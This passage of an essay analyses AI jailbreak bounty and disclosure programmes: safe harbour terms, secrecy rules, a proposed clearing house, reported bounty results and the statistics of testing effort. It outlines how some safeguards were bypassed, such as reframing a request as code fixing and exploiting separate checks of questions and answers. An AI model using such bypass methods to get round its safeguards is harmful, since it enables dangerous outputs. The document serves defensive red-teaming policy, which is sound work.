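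Safe harbour is supposed to remove these worries. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow its policy in good faith, though it reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, yet asks people to email jailbreaks to the company. Anthropic therefore hasn't clearly promised to protect the people whose testing produces those reports.

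Even where Anthropic's promise applies, it covers only legal action by Anthropic. The company could close a tester's account without breaking the promise, and another company or a prosecutor could still take legal action. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's security bounty makes the same promise and puts jailbreaks out of scope.

Accepted participants in the biological programme have the clearest permission to look for jailbreaks, because its rules provide a model for "authorized red-teaming activities". However, they have given up the right to publish the jailbreaks they find.

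Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that developers adopt broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours and standard rules of engagement for researchers. These rules matter because a tester could check them beforehand instead of relying on the developer's later opinion of her good faith. Cohen and Sherrets co-wrote the paper, so their support isn't independent. Their employer, HackerOne, has also backed an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research. It has asked the US Department of Justice to extend the department's protections for security research to AI research, which suggests HackerOne doesn't think the existing protections are enough.

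HackerOne records AI safe harbour separately from ordinary safe harbour. Its entry for Anthropic's now-closed disclosure programme lists HackerOne's "gold standard" safe harbour but leaves the AI safe harbour field blank. Both fields are blank for Anthropic's current security bounty. Testers would be unwise to rely on protection that isn't listed, though a blank field doesn't prove that protection is missing.

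A safe harbour is useful for jailbreak testing only if it names that testing as an authorised activity and protects the tester's account as well as her legal position. It should also permit enough automated attempts to produce a reproducible report.

### The case against indefinite secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that finders should keep a jailbreak secret while the developer fixes it, but they object to permanent secrecy. Under the older practice in software, a finder waited a few months before publishing and could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. Someone who signs one of the current agreements gives up both freedoms. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of signing.

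Permanent secrecy prevents policymakers and the public from seeing how common serious jailbreaks are and how quickly companies fix them. It may also keep good testers away. Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon paper on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite hostile comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign, including one from a person who worked on similar problems and thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". The comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many or how skilled they are.

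Finders who distrust the official channels may also sell what they know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic itself has called the lack of legitimate, well-paid channels a risk for this reason. By that reasoning, Anthropic's cyber channel has a weakness too, since it pays nothing.

Secrecy can also hide a failed repair. In December, *Anthropic* (2026), an article bylined "newsbot" on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relayed a security researcher's complaint. In July, the researcher and colleagues at CERT had described seven ways to jailbreak large language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the researcher retried one of them, and the same prompts reportedly still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't reply to the reports.

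This is a second-hand account from one person, and a later model update could have reintroduced a vulnerability that Anthropic had in fact fixed. But if the account is right, the public learned about the problem only because the researcher was free to describe it. A participant in Anthropic's biological programme would have needed the company's consent to do so.

### The danger of publishing too early

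The same episode shows why "publish after the fix" is not a safe rule by itself. If the researcher had trusted the word "resolved" and published the full prompts, attackers would have had a working bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give reasons to take this risk seriously: the armed group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking, and Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A finder should therefore retest the bypass enough times to detect a low success rate before publishing anything that would help someone repeat it.

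Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own proposal deals with much of this danger. Their limited agreement would still forbid finders from publishing full prompts or harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models were affected.

This is a sensible compromise, but some bypasses are so simple that even a high-level description gives away the method. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to fix code rather than review it for security issues. In such cases, the finder could publish the type of harm, the model affected and the time the developer took, and leave out the method until it no longer works.

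It is also unclear what should happen if the agreed period ends and the bypass still works. In software, publishing the details pressures the company and lets customers protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty product. The likely victims of a jailbreak often don't use the product, so publishing the method would pressure the developer without helping those people protect themselves. It would be better for the finder to announce only that a serious bypass remains unfixed, which creates some of the same pressure and reveals much less to attackers.

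Keeping the method secret becomes less useful over time, because attackers may discover it independently. If there is a 10% chance of this each month, the chance that an attacker has found the method is 47% after six months and 72% after a year. This is a good reason to give developers a deadline but a poor reason to publish a working method, since publication would immediately raise the chance that an attacker has it to nearly 100%.

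Public claims are also hard for readers to assess. After Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X as evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate one. Readers couldn't tell who was right from the screenshots and the denial, and no independent party was responsible for checking.

### Year-round channels and a clearing house

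Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep disclosure channels open all year for both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's biological programme has been open year-round since July, but it covers only one kind of harm, and only accepted applicants can take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share jailbreaks and repairs with each other routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, someone who reports a jailbreak to one company can't assume that the others will hear about it.

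In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC. It would work as follows:

1. It accepts reports from users and researchers throughout the year, checks who they are and has them sign a limited agreement.
2. It grades each report against a common standard, instead of leaving this to the developer.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited period for repairs.
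4. When that period ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a bounty from money that the developers provide.

The clearing house would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. This would give the public most of the information it loses under the present agreements without revealing any prompts.

The proposed clearing house would hold working bypasses for several companies' models, so attackers would have good reason to break into it. It could reduce the danger by deleting its copy of a prompt once the developers had received it, but it would then find it harder to check their repairs. Notifying everyone at once also means that more people know about a bypass before anyone has fixed it. Since the developers would pay for the bounties, they could weaken the clearing house by withdrawing their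 money if they disliked its figures.

FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC is an early step towards such a body, but developers don't have to take part. Anthropic has promised to notify US government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. This is useful, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the promise doesn't extend to its competitors.

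### One bypass, three developers

Suppose a biologist in Anthropic's private programme finds a universal jailbreak that makes Claude answer dangerous biological questions. She wonders whether it also works on models from OpenAI and Google, but her agreement with Anthropic doesn't authorise her to test them. OpenAI would authorise a test if it accepted her into its own private programme, while Google's reward programme excludes jailbreaks. If she tries the prompt anyway to find out whether the two companies need a warning, she may break both companies' usage policies.

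Suppose she does try it, and it works on both. What she may do next depends on the terms she has accepted:

| Terms | Tell the other two developers? | Publish? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological programme | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI's biological programme | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with OpenAI's consent | Up to $50,000 |
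| Anthropic's cyber channel, if this were a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, after coordinating the timing | None |
| Email to Anthropic, without joining a programme | Probably | Probably, after coordinating the timing | None promised |
| The proposed limited agreement | Yes | In outline, after a fix or an agreed period | Depends on the programme |
| The proposed clearing house | It would tell them for her | Yes, within the limited agreement, after the period for repairs | A bounty that the developers fund |

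Under her present agreement, the biologist should report the jailbreak to Anthropic and ask for written permission to send it to the other two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether either company's agreement allows such reports. She might argue that the weakness in OpenAI's model is a separate finding, but the prompt is the same, and Anthropic's rules cover "any jailbreaks". If she belongs to both programmes, she has made each company a similar promise and could break both by reporting the same prompt twice.

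Anthropic could itself pass on the jailbreak, since its rules allow it to share what participants submit and it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. This may be the quickest lawful route, but the participant couldn't check whether Anthropic had shared the jailbreak.

If she had never joined a programme, she could have emailed the jailbreak to Anthropic without signing anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind. They slightly understate what Anthropic's email address offers, but they are right that the company's safe harbour may not cover her. The table has "probably" for a similar reason. Anthropic's policy encourages finders to report separately to every affected company, but it is for technical vulnerabilities and excludes model testing.

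The cyber channel would give her the most freedom of any existing programme. It would let her warn other developers, but she may have nowhere to send the warning, because neither OpenAI nor Google has an open channel meant for jailbreaks.

The three companies are also unlikely to finish their repairs at the same time. Suppose one takes two weeks, another takes six, and the third never replies. If she had to coordinate only with the first, she could publish after two weeks, while the other two models were still vulnerable. If all three had to agree, the silent company could block publication indefinitely. A clearing house could set one date for everyone. On that date, she could publish an outline of her finding and name the companies that had fixed the flaw, but keep the prompt secret as long as it worked on any of the three models.

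## What have these programmes found, and what does that show?

Participants in the private programmes are not allowed to discuss their findings, so the public depends on the developers for results. Anthropic has published detailed figures for several bounties, but OpenAI has published very little. Even detailed figures are hard to interpret, because finding few weaknesses could mean that the safeguard is strong or that participants did not test it very hard.

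### Anthropic's first bounty and public challenge

In a bounty announced in August 2024, Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get past the classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that produced detailed answers to all ten questions.

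The prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a version that reduced both problems. In a test of this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows that all 339 passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who passed none.

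Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic offered no money at first, but added prizes on the third day and eventually paid the four winners $55,000. That is about $15 for every hour the 339 participants spent in total, although 335 of them received nothing.

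The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions.

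The two results are too close to show that the 2024 prototype was stronger than the 2025 demonstration system. If testers find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing will produce none about 44% of the time.

### Results for four later systems

In May 2025, Anthropic ran a short bounty on new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it ended, Anthropic (2025) announced that participants would move on to Claude Opus 4, but gave no results. Cunningham and colleagues later published bounty results for four systems, the first of which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't name the campaigns, but the May bounty was probably one of them.

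Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its rubric score was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five questions. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that got answers to all eight.

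| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier that reads answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap first check, costlier second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

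Testers had exploited the fact that the previous generation of safeguards checked questions and answers separately, so Anthropic built a classifier that reads them together. Attacks of this kind also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A successful bypass may therefore produce worse help than the same model would give without safeguards.

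The production version had the lowest rate of findings per attempt, but this is only moderate evidence that it is stronger. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what Anthropic changed in response to the one finding.

Anthropic also changed the bounty between systems, which makes the results harder to compare. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the four old questions with their rubrics. This should have made testing more productive, so the low counts are more impressive. But Anthropic also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, which may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that got answers to only six questions.

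Anthropic describes earlier bounties as successful in the rules for its current biological programme, but the rules do not give the number of participants, findings or payments. A June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, includes a different kind of bounty, a live one for prompt injection across several products. Anthropic also reported that month that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. These results are not evidence about jailbreaks, because a model can resist hidden instructions on a web page and still give dangerous answers to its own user.

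### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI announced the rules and prizes for its biological campaigns but does not appear to have published any results. The public doesn't know how many people took part, how long they worked, whether anyone won a prize or what OpenAI changed afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) described a "ten-level" challenge, so the company could at least publish how many people passed each level, as Anthropic did for its own challenge.

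When OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026, the increase also applied to GPT-5.5, which testers had been attacking since the spring. OpenAI didn't give a reason in its announcement. It may be that nobody had won the original $25,000, that OpenAI wanted more or better testers, or that it was matching the reward to the risk.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an OpenAI programme has rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that its average payment over the latest three months was $250. The programme it describes covers hijacked agents, requires attacks to work at least half the time and excludes jailbreaks, which matches the rules of OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty. The critique discusses the biological bounty separately.

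An earlier news report supports this reading. Days after the March 2026 launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, listed two rewards averaging $500. A later total of six is plausible, but the forum post is the only source for that figure and for the $250 average. The post also dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. The post's author may have confused it with OpenAI's first biological campaign, which began that July, or Bugcrowd's page may date from before the public launch.

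According to the post, $250 is both the average and the minimum payment, which would mean that every reward in those three months was the minimum. Quinn reports that the maximum was $7,500, so OpenAI apparently regarded the recent findings as minor.

The number of rewards may understate what people found. OpenAI says its staff can move reports between the Safety Bug Bounty and its older security bounty, so a safety report could be counted in the security total. The security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the Safety Bug Bounty's launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The gap between 409 and six is not a fair measure of safety, because the security bounty is much older and accepts more familiar faults.

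### How much testing does it take to find a weakness?

Suppose a safeguard has one weakness, and each hour of testing has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. If the hours are independent, the chance that 1,000 hours all miss it is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. The chance is still 22% after 3,000 hours, and falls to 5% only after about 6,000.

If a programme finds nothing in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one finding per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's 2024 result therefore rules out a rate of one break every hundred hours, but testers might still be able to break the safeguard once every few thousand hours.

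Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system and made one high-risk finding. Ten people working 40 hours a week would put in that many hours in just over four weeks, so the time required would be a modest obstacle for a determined group. But the group would lack the testers' permission and free access, and Anthropic might ban their accounts before they succeeded.

Real hours are not independent. Testers begin with the same public techniques, share ideas and return to methods that have worked for them before, so the thousandth hour often repeats an earlier one. They also differ in skill. Suppose only one tester in 20 has the skill to find the weakness, and that a skilled tester has a 1 in 100 chance each hour. The average chance per hour is still 1 in 2,000, but the result now depends on how many people share the work:

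| Who does the 1,000 hours | Chance that everyone misses the weakness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one hour each | 61% |
| 10 people, 100 hours each | 72% |
| 2 people, 500 hours each | 90% |

With only two testers, there is a 90% chance that neither has the necessary skill, and extra hours don't help.

Dividing the work among too many testers is also a mistake, because each tester builds on what they learned in earlier hours. Nobody made a high-risk finding on Anthropic's production system in under 30 hours. If every tester needs 30 hours to understand a safeguard, 1,000 people spending an hour each will find nothing. Participants spent an average of about 16 hours on the 2024 bounty and about 11 on the 2025 challenge. Some surely spent much longer, but many probably stopped before they had a realistic chance. A programme should therefore publish how the hours were distributed among testers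 as well as the total.

### Why might a programme find little?

A strong safeguard is only one possible reason for a low number of findings. The forum post considers it the most likely explanation for OpenAI's six rewards, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI accepts too little. Without more figures, there is no good reason to prefer one of these explanations. Each should leave different traces in a programme's records:

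| Possible reason | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Strong safeguard | Skilled people worked for many hours and found most of the weaknesses planted as a test, but few others |
| Few skilled testers | Most participants had little relevant experience and missed planted weaknesses that experts find quickly |
| Low rewards | Capable people joined but soon stopped, and did more work when the reward rose |
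| Narrow scope | Staff rejected many reports of real harms because the rules didn't cover them |
| Strict grading | Many attacks narrowly failed, and a second assessor would have accepted some of them |

Several of these can be true at once. A low reward may be why few skilled people take part, and a narrow scope may discourage them further.

Anthropic's results depend heavily on how attacks are graded. By the strictest count, testers broke the previous generation of classifiers four times, but 13 attacks got answers to at least six of the eight questions. In the public challenge, four participants got every answer, but only one used a method that Anthropic accepted as clearly universal. A company that published only the number of universal jailbreaks would leave out most of what its testers had achieved.

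Grading can also be too generous. An AI grader following the rubric instructions in the research paper on the 2024 bounty, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), checks how many expected topics an answer covers and whether it uses key terms in the right context. Like 0DIN's tests, such a grader could pass an answer whose details are wrong. Automatic graders can also fail to give a grade at all. The one in the 2025 challenge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

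*Planted weaknesses* are the best way to measure how thoroughly people searched. The developer adds several known weaknesses to the test copy of its system, doesn't tell participants which they are, and pays the same for them as for real ones. Suppose participants find eight of ten planted weaknesses and four real ones. If the real ones were equally hard to find, participants probably found about 80% of them too, which suggests there were about five in total and about one remains. If participants had found only one of the ten planted weaknesses, a low number of real findings would be very weak evidence that the system had few weaknesses.

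This works only if the planted weaknesses resemble the real ones. Planting old jailbreaks that anyone can look up would make the testers seem more thorough than they were. The developer must also keep the planted weaknesses out of the public product. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a result from such a test.

### What testers outside the bounties found

Independent testing can reveal weaknesses that a bounty's participants missed. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the third of Anthropic's four systems and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

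This is the clearest evidence that a bounty that finds no universal jailbreaks can overstate a safeguard's strength. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many hours the experts spent, so their result can't show how much more productive the experts were. They also don't say whether outside experts failed to break the later production version or didn't test it as much.

FAR.AI found that the same attacks broke only two of four leading models, which allows a direct comparison of their safeguards. Separate bounties don't allow this, because Anthropic and OpenAI use different questions, testers and rewards. If one reported three jailbreaks and the other ten, nobody could tell from those counts which had the better safeguards.

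Automated studies can also cover more harms than a bounty. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A safeguard could do well in such a study and badly in Anthropic's bounty, or the reverse, because the study estimates how often known attacks work across many subjects, while the bounty measures how hard it is for people to invent a new attack for eight questions.

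Companies may also search their own records for successful jailbreaks. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only public information. It also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to get genuinely dangerous material. This kind of review covers far more conversations than a bounty, but it can find only jailbreaks that the company's monitoring detects.

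Bounty testers cannot find some failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. No tester attacking the public product could have discovered this. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that faults in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier. A developer therefore has to check for itself that its safeguards are running everywhere they should.

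### What should a programme publish?

After each campaign, or once a year for a standing programme, a developer should publish:

- the number of active testers, their relevant experience and how many hours each group worked;
- the number of reports received, with the reasons for rejecting them;
- the valid findings, by severity and by how many questions each answered;
- the time it took to make each finding, and the total payments;
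- the repairs, with success rates before and after;
- the number of planted weaknesses and how many the testers found.

None of this requires the developer to reveal a prompt or a dangerous answer. Real examples of accepted and rejected reports, which the forum post also calls for, would help testers understand the rules, though in biology the developer may have to fix the vulnerability before publishing even a summary.

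Developers may worry that a high number of findings would embarrass them, especially if their competitors publish nothing. A high number can be a good sign if the developer repaired the weaknesses quickly, which is another reason to publish the repairs alongside the findings. Common definitions of a finding would also help, since a company can now lower its total by requiring a jailbreak to get the model to answer more questions before it counts.

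Suppose the publisher of detective novels releases these figures after three months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Testers | 60 people worked 900 hours, and six of them did 540 of those hours |
| Reports | 48 |
| Rejected | 20 out of scope, 14 duplicates, eight that staff could not reproduce |
| Valid | Six, of which four were planted and two were new |
| Planted weaknesses | Five, of which testers found four |
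| Repairs | Both new weaknesses now work in fewer than 5% of attempts |

Testers found two new weaknesses and four of the five planted ones (80%). The number of new findings alone would support almost any conclusion, but the 80% rate suggests that testers also found most of the real weaknesses of similar difficulty. With only five planted, that rate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%, so there may have been anything from two to about five real weaknesses.

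The figures also point to two possible problems. Six people did most of the work, so the next campaign could miss a great deal if they lost interest. Also, 20 of the 48 reports were out of scope. The publisher needs to state its rules more clearly if those reports all concerned the endings of famous old novels, but it should widen the scope if several described a harm it hadn't considered.
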